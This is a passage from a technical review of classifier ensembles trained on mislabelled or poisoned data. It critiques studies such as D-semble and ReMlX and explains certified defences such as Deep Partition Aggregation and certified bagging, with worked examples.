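Plain accuracy avoids the problem because it scores every model on the same images. At 30% mislabelling, the ensemble still leads by 7.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points on the traffic signs, so accuracy delta exaggerated a real advantage. The 2021 study gives plain accuracies only for clean data and 30% faults, so accuracy delta is the only evidence for the ensemble at other fault rates.

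The 2022 comparison depends even more on accuracy delta. It reports the techniques' accuracy on clean data but not on faulty data, and it doesn't state whether the harder images were left out for the ensemble, as they were in the 2021 study. Even if it used the same images for every technique, accuracy delta would hide differences in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without faults, the ensemble scored 85% and an unprotected ResNet50 scored 93%, so ResNet50 could lose about 8.6% of its correct answers and still be as accurate as an ensemble that had lost none.

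### How the comparison favoured ensembles

The choice of members gave the ensemble another advantage. Chan and colleagues picked the five networks with the lowest accuracy deltas when unprotected, then used accuracy delta to compare the ensemble with the other techniques. They applied those techniques to each network, including ones that the ensemble left out. The X-ray example therefore compared an ensemble of five more resilient networks with four techniques applied to ResNet50, a less resilient network that was not a member. Label smoothing still matched the ensemble. A fairer test would also have applied smoothing to the most resilient of the five members.

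The study tested one technique from each family, using the settings its inventors recommended. Settings can matter a great deal. Rolnick and colleagues chose a new learning rate for every noise level, and their single networks tolerated far more wrong labels than the unprotected X-ray network did. The poor results for robust loss and label correction may therefore reflect the versions or settings tested rather than the families as a whole.

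The selection rules also excluded techniques that start from pretrained networks, those designed for datasets with naturally occurring faults, and combinations of several methods. The study therefore did not test an ensemble whose members all train with smoothed labels, the obvious combination of its two most successful techniques.

The type of fault also favoured voting, because mislabelling spread evenly across the classes makes mistaken networks more likely to choose different wrong classes. In their 2025 study, *D-semble*, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work mostly spread faults this way, and they switch to more realistic patterns and to balanced accuracy. They also found large differences in accuracy between ensembles built from one pool of networks, so results for a single hand-picked ensemble may not apply to others.

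### Several networks or one larger one

Five networks use about five times as much computation as one, and neither classification study tested a single network that used a comparable amount. A larger network might have gained as much as the ensemble did.

The evidence for ensembles is mixed when labels are clean. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that one larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy and the other benefits that researchers often attribute to ensembles, such as better uncertainty estimates and better performance on unfamiliar kinds of input.

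*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) gives a mathematical analysis of simplified networks in which the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. Making such a network M times as large reduces the variance caused by its random starting values to about 1/M of the original, as does averaging M separate networks of the original size. In experiments with ordinary neural networks, ensembles and single networks with the same total number of weights also performed about equally well.

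Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, found that when the total number of weights was large enough, dividing them among several networks usually worked better than using a single network. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, sixteen narrow networks together reached 82.5% accuracy, while a single wide network with the same total number of weights reached 80.6%.

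Wrong labels could make ensembles more useful, because they increase variance, the kind of error that averaging reduces. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that variance rose when some training labels were replaced with random ones. The increase was large enough to produce "double descent", in which test error first falls as networks get larger, then rises to a peak and falls again. The peak tends to occur where a network has just enough weights to fit its training data.

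*Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) analyses this peak in a simplified model. Wrong labels make it higher, and both ensembles and bagging can remove it. A developer can also avoid the peak by using a single network large enough to be well past it, so theory doesn't settle which option is better on faulty data. An experiment could compare a five-member ensemble with a single network given five times the computation of each member, training both on the same wrong labels.

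### Evidence from another group

In *United We Stand*, Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (2023) of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested a different type of ensemble on mislabelled data. All the networks had the same architecture and were trained on the full dataset. They differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The researchers mislabelled 20%, 40% or 60% of the images, either spreading the wrong labels evenly across the classes or giving all the mislabelled images in a class the same wrong label.

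These ensembles also outperformed a single network by only a little on clean data, but by much more when wrong labels caused overfitting. This supports Chan and colleagues' main finding without relying on accuracy delta or a hand-picked set of architectures. It also shows that an ensemble can benefit from voting even if its members share a design, although the study does not test whether different designs would help more.

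Stern and colleagues examined how mistakes were distributed across the networks in ensembles of five. In many of their experiments, most wrong predictions got only one or two votes, so the other networks could outvote them. On harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, more of the wrong predictions got a majority of the votes, and voting could not correct those.

Voting did not stop memorisation from lowering the ensemble's accuracy as training continued, though the ensemble remained more accurate than a single network. The timing of the vote and the choice of single network for comparison therefore both matter. The five techniques in the 2022 study did not include early stopping, although it needs only one network and, at the right epoch, would have prevented most of the loss of accuracy in Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST experiments. If an ensemble votes only at the end of training, much of its apparent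 advantage may come from the weakness of single networks at that point.

Stern and colleagues used the history of training to improve the vote. Their method counts the predictions that each network makes throughout training and chooses the class with the most votes overall:

agreement for class c = votes for c over all epochs / (number of networks × number of epochs)

Suppose five networks train for 100 epochs and a test photograph shows a cat. All five predict "cat" for the first 40 epochs. Then three of them switch to "dog" and the other two don't change. An ordinary vote at the end gives "dog", by three to two. Over all 100 epochs, "cat" has 320 votes (5 × 40 + 2 × 60) and "dog" has 180, so the new method chooses "cat".

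The method works because correct predictions tend to last for more epochs and be shared by more networks than wrong ones. In tests on image and text datasets, it eliminated the loss of accuracy from overfitting in almost all cases except those with extreme rates of mislabelling. It often did better than stopping the ensemble at its best epoch, because the networks continued to learn useful patterns while memorising wrong labels. Each prediction takes a lot of computation, however, because the system has to run a saved copy of every network for each epoch it counts. Counting all 100 epochs for five networks would require 500 predictions for every new image, though the developer can count only some of the epochs.

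## Choosing and weighting the members

Ensembles built from the same pool of networks can differ widely in how well they tolerate faults. For *D-semble*, Chan and colleagues trained seven network designs on CIFAR-10 with 10% to 50% of the labels wrong, then tested all 35 possible three-network ensembles. With 10% of the labels wrong, the best ensemble's balanced accuracy was 0.16 higher than the worst's. With 50% wrong, the gap was 0.47.

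The best trio at one fault rate may not be the best at another, and developers usually don't know the fault rate. Chan and colleagues therefore identified the trio that stayed closest to the top score across all five rates (ConvNet, ResNet50 and VGG11) and the trio that stayed closest to the bottom. They also report a maximum gap of 0.38, apparently between these two fixed trios. Both gaps are far larger than the 7.2 percentage points by which the seven-network ensemble of 2021 beat its best member on CIFAR-10 at 30% mislabelling, so a badly chosen ensemble could easily do worse than a good single network.

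### Measuring how members differ

Testing every combination takes time, so it would help to know which property of an ensemble predicts its resilience. Diversity is the obvious candidate, and D-semble combines two measures of it. The disagreement measure compares two members, A and B:

disagreement = (inputs only A gets right + inputs only B gets right) / all inputs

The Shannon equitability index is the measure of vote spread that Chan and colleagues used in 2021 to compare ensembles of three, five and seven networks. Ecologists use it to describe how evenly a community divides among species. If pᵢ is the share of members that vote for class i on a given input and S is the number of classes, the index is

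H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln S

Suppose seven networks classify a handwritten digit. Four vote "1", and the other three vote "2", "3" and "4". The index is −(4/7 × ln 4/7 + 3 × 1/7 × ln 1/7) / ln 10, or 0.50. The table compares this with other possible votes. The disagreement column is an average over the 21 pairs of networks.

| Votes among ten classes | Members that are correct | Disagreement | Shannon index |
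|---|---|---|---|
| All seven agree | All or none | 0 | 0 |
| 4-3 | The four | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 4-1-1-1 | The four | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 4-1-1-1 | None | 0 | 0.50 |
| Seven different classes | One | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The disagreement measure is the same whether the three mistaken networks choose one wrong class or three, and calculating it requires the correct label. An ensemble in operation can calculate the Shannon index for a new image without that label, because the index is the same whether the four networks that agree are right or wrong. Some papers, such as *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023), instead define "disagreement" as the rate at which two classifiers give different predictions. That rate would be 0.71 for a 4-1-1-1 split, whichever networks are right.

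### Useful variety or general failure

In 2021, Chan and colleagues calculated the average Shannon index of their seven-network ensemble on CIFAR-10:

| Wrong labels | All test images | Images with a correct majority | Images without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

At every fault rate, votes were much more scattered when the majority failed, so a scattered vote is a useful warning about an individual image. The average index also rose with the fault rate. Chan and colleagues used R² to measure how closely it followed the ensemble's accuracy delta across fault types and rates. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. R² was 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on the traffic signs, but only 0.11 on MNIST, where the accuracy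 deltas were all small.

The paper concludes that diversity correlates with resilience, but the correlation it found is between more widely spread votes and a greater loss of correct predictions. It also compares one ensemble with itself under different faults, so it does not show whether a more diverse ensemble would have been more resilient to the same faults.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses a simple identity that explains why disagreement is ambiguous. For any two members,

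average error rate = share of inputs both get wrong + ½ × disagreement

More disagreement between members is a good sign only if the members have not become less accurate. Suppose two networks are each wrong on 30% of the inputs. If they are both wrong on 20%, they disagree on 20%. If they are both wrong on only 5%, they disagree on 50%, and a vote could correct many more errors. Now suppose that faulty data make each network wrong on half of the inputs, including 30% that they share. They disagree on 40%, twice as much as the original pair, but they also share more errors.

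Kim found the same pattern when language models voted. Ensembles whose members disagreed more tended to gain less from voting, but after Kim adjusted for the members' accuracy, more disagreement went with larger gains on two of the three benchmarks.

An invented example in the 2021 paper shows that a diversity measure alone can be a poor guide to an ensemble's accuracy. Three models classify two sets of 20,000 inputs. The average of Yule's Q, a measure of how strongly two models' errors are associated, is −0.33 on both sets. Yet a majority vote is correct 97% of the time on one set, where two of the models are nearly always right, and only 25% of the time on the other, where no model is right on much more than half of the inputs.

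Measured diversity can correlate positively or negatively with ensemble accuracy, depending on the measure. *A Diversity-optimized Deep Ensemble Approach for Accurate Plant Leaf Disease Detection* (2025) compared five diversity measures with ensemble accuracy and found correlations from −0.43 to 0.55. The measure proposed in the paper had the highest correlation.

### How D-semble searches

D-semble builds ensembles from the three sources of diversity described earlier: different architectures, random subsets of the data (as in bagging) and snapshots from a single training run. With seven architectures, this gives 21 kinds of member. D-semble allows repeats of the bagged and snapshot kinds, so there are 1,624 possible three-member ensembles. In their paper on D-semble, Chan and colleagues estimate that searching all of them on CIFAR-10 would take about a week.

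D-semble instead uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, discards the worst and produces new ones by recombining and altering the rest. It represents each ensemble as a row of 21 numbers in three blocks of seven, with one number for each architecture. The first block is for networks trained on all the data, the second for bagged networks and the third for snapshots. For example, this row stands for a ConvNet trained on all the data, a bagged DeconvNet and a snapshot of ResNet50:

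1000000 0100000 0000100

In crossover, D-semble cuts two rows at the same two random points and swaps the parts between the cuts. Suppose the other row is

0000001 0010000 0000010

which stands for a VGG16 trained on all the data, a bagged MobileNet and a snapshot of VGG11. If the cuts fall on either side of the middle block, the two ensembles exchange their bagged members. One of the new ensembles then has the ConvNet, the bagged MobileNet and the ResNet50 snapshot.

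Mutation changes individual numbers at random. If it changes the 1 for the ResNet50 snapshot to a 3, the ensemble has five members instead of three. A repair step then removes two members at random. If an ensemble has too few members, the step adds some. Repairing an invalid ensemble instead of discarding it keeps what is useful in it.

In each round, D-semble measures the balanced accuracy of every candidate at several fault rates and averages the results. It injects wrong labels in proportions estimated from the real dataset, so most of them fall on easily confused classes. It also calculates a diversity score:

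diversity = ½ × disagreement + ½ × average Shannon index

The candidates with the lowest combination of accuracy and diversity drop out, and the others produce the next generation.

### Predicting resilience from diversity

Chan and colleagues included diversity because it was a better predictor than accuracy of how ensembles perform when their training data is badly corrupted. They measured the diversity and balanced accuracy of ensembles trained with 10% faults, then used each measure to predict balanced accuracy after training with 50% faults. R² was 0.74 for diversity and 0.39 for balanced accuracy. The fitted line for diversity predicts a balanced accuracy of 0.51 at 50% faults for an ensemble with a diversity of 0.2 at 10% faults, and 0.66 for one with a diversity of 0.6.

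This does not contradict the 2021 result, because the earlier correlation came from one ensemble as faults damaged it, whereas this one comes from comparing different ensembles at the same fault rates. Members that disagree at a 10% fault rate may rely on different features, which would leave some of them less affected when faults increase.

The 0.74 figure may overstate the relationship, however, because it combines ensembles from CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. If the traffic-sign ensembles were both more diverse and more accurate, the pooled data would show a correlation even if diversity and accuracy were unrelated within each dataset. This is plausible, since the ensembles that D-semble selected had an average diversity of 0.56 on the traffic signs and 0.37 on CIFAR-10. The paper does not give separate R² values for the two datasets, which would show whether this happened.

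The scores are also hard to interpret because the paper defines disagreement only for two members. If D-semble averaged disagreement over the three pairs in a trio, no trio could score above 0.48 on the 43 traffic-sign classes, but the reported average is higher than that.

### What the search gained

Chan and colleagues first tested each source of diversity separately, using 35 trios of different architectures, seven bagged trios and seven snapshot trios. They then compared the best trio of each kind. Mixed architectures usually performed best, but there were many exceptions, especially on the chest X-rays and with 50% faults. These exceptions are the main argument for searching across all three sources.

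The comparison is biased towards mixed architectures, because the best of 35 attempts will tend to score higher than the best of seven even if the methods are equally good. Rosales (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, studied another kind of fault by training ensembles on clean images and testing them on corrupted ones, and found that mixing architectures typically did not make them more resilient.

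The full search outperformed four simpler methods:

| Method | D-semble's average gain in resilience | D-semble's search time, relative to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Best bagged ensemble | 9% | 1.5 times |
| Greedy search | 16% | 3 times |
| Random selection | 28% | 4 times |
| Best single network | 32% | 7 times |

Chan and colleagues do not explain how they calculated these percentages, and their more detailed results show smaller gains over the second-best method. With wrong labels, D-semble led that method by an average of 6% on CIFAR-10 and the X-rays, and 4% on the traffic signs. They chose the traffic signs with 10% of labels wrong as a demanding test. In that case, D-semble's balanced accuracy averaged 0.89 over ten runs, compared with 0.87 for greedy search, a statistically significant difference.

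The greedy search was also a weak competitor, because it combined the best single network at each of three fault rates without checking whether they made different mistakes. A common alternative starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the ensemble's score. In *Q(D)O-ES*, Purucker, Schneider and colleagues (2023) used 71 datasets to compare this method with two evolutionary searches, one of which also maintained a varied population of ensembles. The evolutionary searches often ranked higher, but their advantage was statistically significant only on the validation data used to choose the ensembles, not on separate test data.

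When Chan and colleagues removed the diversity score from D-semble and selected candidates by accuracy alone, the search reached a similar accuracy but took 1.4 times as long. With enough time, searches for ensembles of up to three, five or seven members also reached similar accuracies. For a developer who has time for a long search, choosing the right three networks may therefore matter more than adding others.

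For small ensembles, comparing every combination may be even simpler. Each network needs to be trained only once, because its predictions can be reused in every trio that includes it. At each fault rate, 35 training runs would provide all the members: seven networks trained on the full data, three bagged copies of each architecture and seven runs that produce snapshots. A developer could save each network's predictions and compare all 1,624 trios by counting votes, which takes very little computation. The number of combinations becomes a serious obstacle only with larger ensembles or a larger pool of networks.

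### When the only correct member loses

Even a well-chosen ensemble fails when two of its three members make the same mistake. *ReMlX* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a correct member was outvoted on the traffic signs. It used the trio with the highest balanced accuracy at 30% mislabelling, again ConvNet, ResNet50 and VGG11.

| Correct members | Trained on clean data | Trained with 30% mislabelling |
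|---|---|---|
| Three | 79% | 58% |
| Two | 15% | 24% |
| One | 3% | 12% |
| None | 1% | 4% |

Wrong labels quadrupled the share of images that only one member classified correctly. A majority vote was right on about 82% of the images, while a voting rule that always chose a correct member's answer could have reached about 94%.

Giving more weight to the most accurate members does not always help. In one of the paper's examples, ConvNet and DeconvNet classified a "no vehicles permitted" sign as a 100 km/h limit, while VGG11 classified it correctly, although its overall accuracy was 72%, compared with 85% and 82% for the other two. The two mistaken networks had relied on the blank interior of the sign, whereas VGG11 had relied on its thick outline. Agreement between two networks is weaker evidence when they rely on the same features.

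ReMlX therefore adjusts each member's weight for each image according to which parts of the image the networks use. If all the members agree, it returns their answer immediately. Otherwise, it produces a saliency map for each member, a grid of numbers showing how strongly each pixel influenced the prediction. It does this with Smooth Gradients, which adds random noise to several copies of the image, calculates how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel and averages the results.

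ReMlX then compares the maps in pairs. It treats each map as a long list of numbers and calculates the cosine distance between two lists, A and B:

distance = 1 − (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The distance is 0 if two networks rely on the same pixels in the same proportions, and grows as their maps become less alike. A member's diversity, δ, is its average distance from the other members.

A network can also have an unusual map because it is paying attention to nothing in particular. ReMlX checks for this by measuring sparseness, σ, the share of values in the map that are close to zero. A network that relies on a small part of the image has high sparseness, and one that gives some importance to every pixel has low sparseness. The member's weight is

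weight = c × δ × tanh(20σ)

where c is its confidence in its prediction. The last factor is nearly 1 unless the sparseness is very low. At a sparseness of 0.1 it is 0.96, and at 0.02 it is 0.38. A class wins if it receives at least half of the total weight. If no class does, Chan and colleagues count the result as an error.

The next table uses invented figures for three networks, each with a sparseness of 0.3.

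| Network | Prediction | Distances from the other two | Average distance | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 km/h limit | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.315 |
| B | 100 km/h limit | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.315 |
| C | No vehicles (correct) | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 |

Network C wins by 0.72 to 0.63. If its confidence were also 0.70, its weight would be 0.56 and it would lose. A lone member can't outweigh two others through diversity alone, because the average distances of A and B add up to C's average distance plus the distance between A and B. It also needs higher confidence or sparseness.

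The paper is inconsistent about this step. It defines cosine distance as higher for more diverse networks, but later describes higher values as less diverse and says that ReMlX uses the reciprocal. The reciprocal of the distance as first defined would give the unusual network less weight. Chan and colleagues may have meant the reciprocal of similarity, which favours the unusual network much more strongly. In the example, C would then win even with equal confidence.

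A real case suggests that the lone member may still need high confidence. In *Harnessing Explainability to Improve ML Ensemble Resilience* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, VGG11 correctly recognised a slippery-road sign that ConvNet and DeconvNet mistook for a dangerous left curve. The similarity (R²) between saliency maps was 0.72 for the two mistaken networks, and 0.53 and 0.36 between VGG11 and each of them. If each network were weighted by the reciprocal of its average similarity to the others, VGG11 would have a weight of 2.25 and the other two a combined weight of 3.45. VGG11 would then need to be about 1.5 times as confident as the others to win, but all three networks had confidences below 0.5.

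### How much ReMlX improved the vote

Chan and colleagues tested ReMlX on CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and the chest X-rays, with up to 50% of the training data faulty. The strongest competitor was stacking, in which another model learns how to combine the members' predictions. ReMlX was 12% more resilient than stacking on average and took 15% longer to classify an image. It was 16% more resilient than bagging, 21% more than fixed weights based on each member's accuracy, and 24% more than both majority voting and averaged probabilities.

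ReMlX added much less overhead than stacking but about 4.5 times as much as majority voting, mostly because it has to produce saliency maps. On the traffic signs, the overhead averaged 0.07 seconds per image and never exceeded 0.32 seconds. Chan and colleagues compare this with the 0.83 seconds they cite as an industry standard for a self-driving car to hand over control.

The 24% advantage over majority voting should be read with some caution. In the traffic-sign test with 30% mislabelling, perfect weighting would have raised the share of correct answers from 82% to 94%, a relative improvement of only 15%. The average must therefore include conditions with much larger gains or come from a different calculation, which the paper doesn't describe.

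A weighting rule can also make a correct vote wrong. When two members are right, the third may have the unusual saliency map and receive the highest weight. In the same test, 24% of the images had two correct members and 12% had one. If the two mistaken members choose the same class, the vote is two to one in both cases, so overturning every such vote would lose more correct answers than it gained. A rule improves accuracy only if it overturns wrong majorities at more than twice the rate of correct ones. Chan and colleagues report that ReMlX corrected many wrong majorities and seldom overturned correct ones.

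Its success depends on whether the saliency maps show what the networks use. To test five methods of producing the maps, Chan and colleagues changed pixels that each map marked as important and observed the effect on the prediction. Smooth Gradients was among the best, but no method's correlation exceeded about 0.3. The earlier paper also examined 30 low-confidence errors and found no simple combination of map similarity and confidence that separated images on which one of two networks was right from those on which both were wrong.

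Other ways of adapting an ensemble to each input have shown smaller benefits. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, tested methods that choose the classifiers most likely to be right on each input. On five datasets with 10% of the labels corrupted, no method was best on all of them. The best selection method on each dataset was never a full percentage point more accurate than an ordinary random forest.

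### Is a simple majority enough?

In 2021, Chan and colleagues concluded that simple majority voting was usually sufficient and that other voting schemes might add little, but in 2025 they called simple majority voting insufficient when training data are faulty. The two studies differed in several ways that could explain the change.

The 2021 ensembles had seven members, so four had to be wrong for a correct class to lose its majority, compared with two in an ensemble of three. But ensemble size can't be the whole explanation. *ReMlX* also tested ensembles of five and seven on the traffic signs, and majority voting did not improve significantly with size and still performed worse than ReMlX.

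The pattern of faults probably matters more. The 2021 study spread wrong labels evenly, which favoured voting, whereas the 2025 study concentrated them on easily confused classes, so the networks were more likely to make the same mistakes. The scoring also became stricter, because balanced accuracy includes the difficult images that the ensemble's accuracy delta leaves out.

The earlier conclusion also had less evidence behind it. Chan and colleagues found little difference between majority and plurality voting, which both give every member the same weight, but they did not test stacking, accuracy-based weights or anything like ReMlX. The 2021 results therefore show that majority voting often worked, but do not rule out a better rule. No experiment has varied ensemble size, fault pattern and voting rule separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

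### Choosing members on the test set

*D-semble* and *ReMlX* both appear to choose their ensembles using the same test set on which they evaluate them. *D-semble* defines its diversity measures and calculates balanced accuracy on the test set, and it describes no separate validation set. For *ReMlX*, Chan and colleagues selected the most resilient of 84 possible trios for each type and rate of fault, and they also described no separate set for the selection. They based the factor of 20 in the sparseness formula on results from the traffic-sign test images.

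Selecting the highest of many scores favours ensembles that happened to do well on the test images. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 1.6 points on the 624 test X-rays. If 35 three-member ensembles were equally good and their scores were independent, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high, or 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 3 points on the X-rays. The actual bias should be smaller because the ensembles share members. It is unlikely to explain the whole advantage on CIFAR-10, but it could account for a noticeable part of a 6% lead on the X-rays.

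The usual solution is to choose the ensemble on validation data and measure its accuracy on a test set used only once. Even then, a long search can find an ensemble that fits the validation data unusually well, a problem that *GeNeX* (2026) calls validation overfitting. Purucker and colleagues suggest that searching for diverse ensembles can increase this risk.

A developer also needs reliable labels for the selection. Chan and colleagues assume that test labels are correct but acknowledge that this may not always be true. They intend D-semble for projects that begin with a small dataset, which people can inspect and clean, and later move to a larger one with an unknown fault rate. The developer injects faults into the small dataset, chooses an ensemble and retrains it on the large one. This is realistic for some projects, but a developer with clean data has other options, such as label correction,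 which did well on the X-rays when half of the labels outside the clean set were wrong.

If the validation set contains the same errors as the training data, the search can favour the wrong ensemble. Suppose 30 of 100 cat photographs in the validation set show short-snouted cats mislabelled "dog", and the training set has the same fault. An ensemble that recognises all 100 cats would score 70%, while one that has learned the error would score 100%. Searching through more ensembles would make the developer more likely to find one that reproduces the error.

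## Guarantees against a limited number of corrupted samples

Fault-injection experiments show how an ensemble performs under the faults that researchers chose to inject. An attacker can choose others, and many defences that did well in published tests have failed against attacks designed specifically to beat them. Some ensembles come with a proof that a given prediction would stay the same however an attacker changed up to a certain number of training samples. This number is called the prediction's certified radius.

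### One sample, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained such a proof by letting each training sample reach only one member of the ensemble. Their method has three steps:

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns a sample into a number, assigns each sample to one of k disjoint parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the number of the part.
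2. The developer trains one model on each part.
3. The k models take a plurality vote. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The hash must depend on the sample alone. If it depended on a sample's position in the dataset, inserting one image could move all the later images to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each part and fix the random starting values.

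The proof is short. Suppose an attacker inserts or deletes r samples. Each of them changes the contents of one part, so at most r parts change. A model whose part has not changed is the same model as before and votes the same way, so at most r votes change. The worst outcome for the leading class is that all r votes move to its closest rival, which narrows the gap by two votes each time. If the leading class has n₁ votes and the rival n₂, the prediction survives as long as

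n₁ − r ≥ n₂ + r, which is the same as r ≤ (n₁ − n₂)/2

This assumes that the leading class wins ties. If the rival wins them, the leading class must stay at least one vote ahead, and the condition becomes r ≤ (n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2. The certified radius is the largest whole number r that meets the condition for every rival.

Suppose that 34 of 50 models vote "cat", 10 vote "dog" and the other six choose other classes. Inserting or deleting 12 training samples could bring the count to 22 each. If "cat" comes before "dog" in the list of classes, it wins the tie, and the prediction is safe against 12 changes. If "dog" comes first, the prediction is safe against only 11 changes, which could narrow the vote to 23 to 21. The guarantee can never cover more changes than half the number of models, so even a unanimous vote of 50 is safe against at most 25.

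The proof holds regardless of the attacker's skill or the content of the poisoned samples. It covers every input, including an image that carries a backdoor trigger. A few patched training images can affect only a few members of the ensemble, so they can't introduce the same backdoor into all of them.

The proof guarantees that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that an ensemble classifies correctly with at least a given radius. The guarantee also works in reverse, from altered data to clean data. A developer normally has only the dataset that an attacker may already have altered. If the number of alterations is within the radius calculated from that dataset, the clean data would have produced the same prediction.

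### Changed labels

Relabelling an image counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting the image with its old label and inserting it with a new one. If the hash depends on the label, the two versions can belong to different parts, and one relabelled image can alter two votes. A radius of 12 then covers only six relabelled images. The pixel-sum hash ignores labels, so a relabelled image stays in its part and alters at most one vote. Changing the pixels can still move an image to another part.

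Levine and Feizi also designed a semi-supervised version to defend against attackers who can change labels but not images. It sorts the images by their pixel values and assigns them to the parts in turn. The sorting doesn't use labels, so each flipped label affects only one part and the radius is measured directly in flipped labels.

Under this assumption the images are trustworthy, so every member can learn from all of them as long as it uses only its own part's labels. On CIFAR-10, one network first learned general visual features from the unlabelled images, and each member then trained a simple classifier on those features. With 1,000 parts, each member had only 50 labels. Members were right on 75.8% of test images on average, and the ensemble was right on 89.0%. For half of the test images, the ensemble's prediction was correct and safe against 392 flipped labels, compared with 175 for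 the best earlier method. The ensemble's corresponding figures were 645 on MNIST and 176 on the traffic signs.

These results depend heavily on the images being clean. An attacker who could alter the images might corrupt the shared features, which would affect every member of the ensemble at once.

### The price of more parts

Increasing the number of parts raises the largest possible radius but leaves each model with less training data. Levine and Feizi's results for the basic method, which covers any insertion or deletion, show both effects. The last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

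| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Average accuracy of a member | Accuracy of the ensemble | Changes tolerated for half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
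| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

When the MNIST training set is split into 3,000 parts, each model trains on about 20 images and is wrong half of the time. The vote is still right on 93.4% of the test images because the wrong votes are spread over the nine other digits. CIFAR-10 is too hard for models trained on so few images. Splitting it into 1,000 parts would allow a radius of up to 500, but the ensemble misclassifies more than half of the images even without an attack.

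Even with 50 parts, the ensemble's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data is more than 20 percentage points below the 92.8% that Chan and colleagues' best single network reached. A developer who uses the ensemble loses this accuracy even if no attack takes place.

The best number of parts depends on the size of the attack. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 10 changes is 46.4% with 50 parts and 44.3% with 250. Against 20 changes, it is 19.4% with 50 parts and 34.0% with 250.

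### Random samples instead of fixed parts

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a similar result for bagging. Each member trains on s examples drawn at random, with replacement, from a dataset of n. If an attacker modifies r examples, the chance that a member's sample contains at least one of them is

q = 1 − (1 − r/n)ˢ

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a randomly trained member votes for the leading class and for the runner-up, and let q be the probability that the corrupted samples affect a member. At worst, every affected member switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, so the prediction stays the same if p₁ − p₂ is greater than 2q.

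If each member sees 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, then 15.4% of the members see at least one of 100 modified images, and the leading class must be ahead by more than 30.7 percentage points for the guarantee to hold. With 1,000 members trained this way, Jia and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 poisoned examples. They also proved that the guarantee cannot be extended to more poisoned examples without assumptions about how the members learn.

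This formula gives no guarantee for ordinary bagging. Each member's sample is as large as the dataset, so a single modified example appears in the samples of about 63% of the members. The leading class would then need a lead of 126 percentage points, which is impossible. Certified bagging therefore needs small samples, which reduce accuracy just as small parts do.

The certificate is probabilistic, because nobody can train a member on every possible sample. Jia and colleagues estimated p₁ and p₂ from the 1,000 members they trained and allowed for sampling error, so that the chance of any error among the 10,000 test-set certificates was at most 0.1%. Wang and colleagues object that a service which keeps receiving new images will eventually exceed any such limit, whereas certificates from a fixed partition have no chance of error.

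Wang and colleagues also compared certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. Methods based on random sampling stayed below 40% against 10 poisoned samples and below 25% against 20. Methods based on fixed partitions reached about 46% and 34%. The comparison is slightly unfair to bagging because its proof counts a modified example as one change instead of two.

### Reusing samples and adding a run-off

Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation uses each sample in several models. It cuts the data into k × d pieces and gives each piece to d of the k × d models. With k = 50 and d = 16, there are 800 pieces and 800 models. Each model trains on 16 pieces, a fiftieth of the data, as before. One altered sample reaches 16 of the 800 models, the same share as one model in 50.

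The radius can be larger because some of those 16 models may already vote for the wrong class. Suppose that 10 of them vote "cat", four vote "dog" and two vote "frog". An attacker who changed all 16 votes to "dog" would reduce the lead of "cat" over "dog" by two for each "cat" vote, by one for each "frog" vote and by nothing for the four models that already vote "dog". The lead would shrink by 22 votes, compared with 32 if all 16 models had voted "cat". The certificate adds up the largest of these reductions, one piece at a time, to find how many altered samples it would take to eliminate the lead.

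*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes how the models vote. In the basic method, a model that votes for neither of the top two classes has no effect on the gap between them. In Run-Off Election, those two classes go to a second round, where every model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher.

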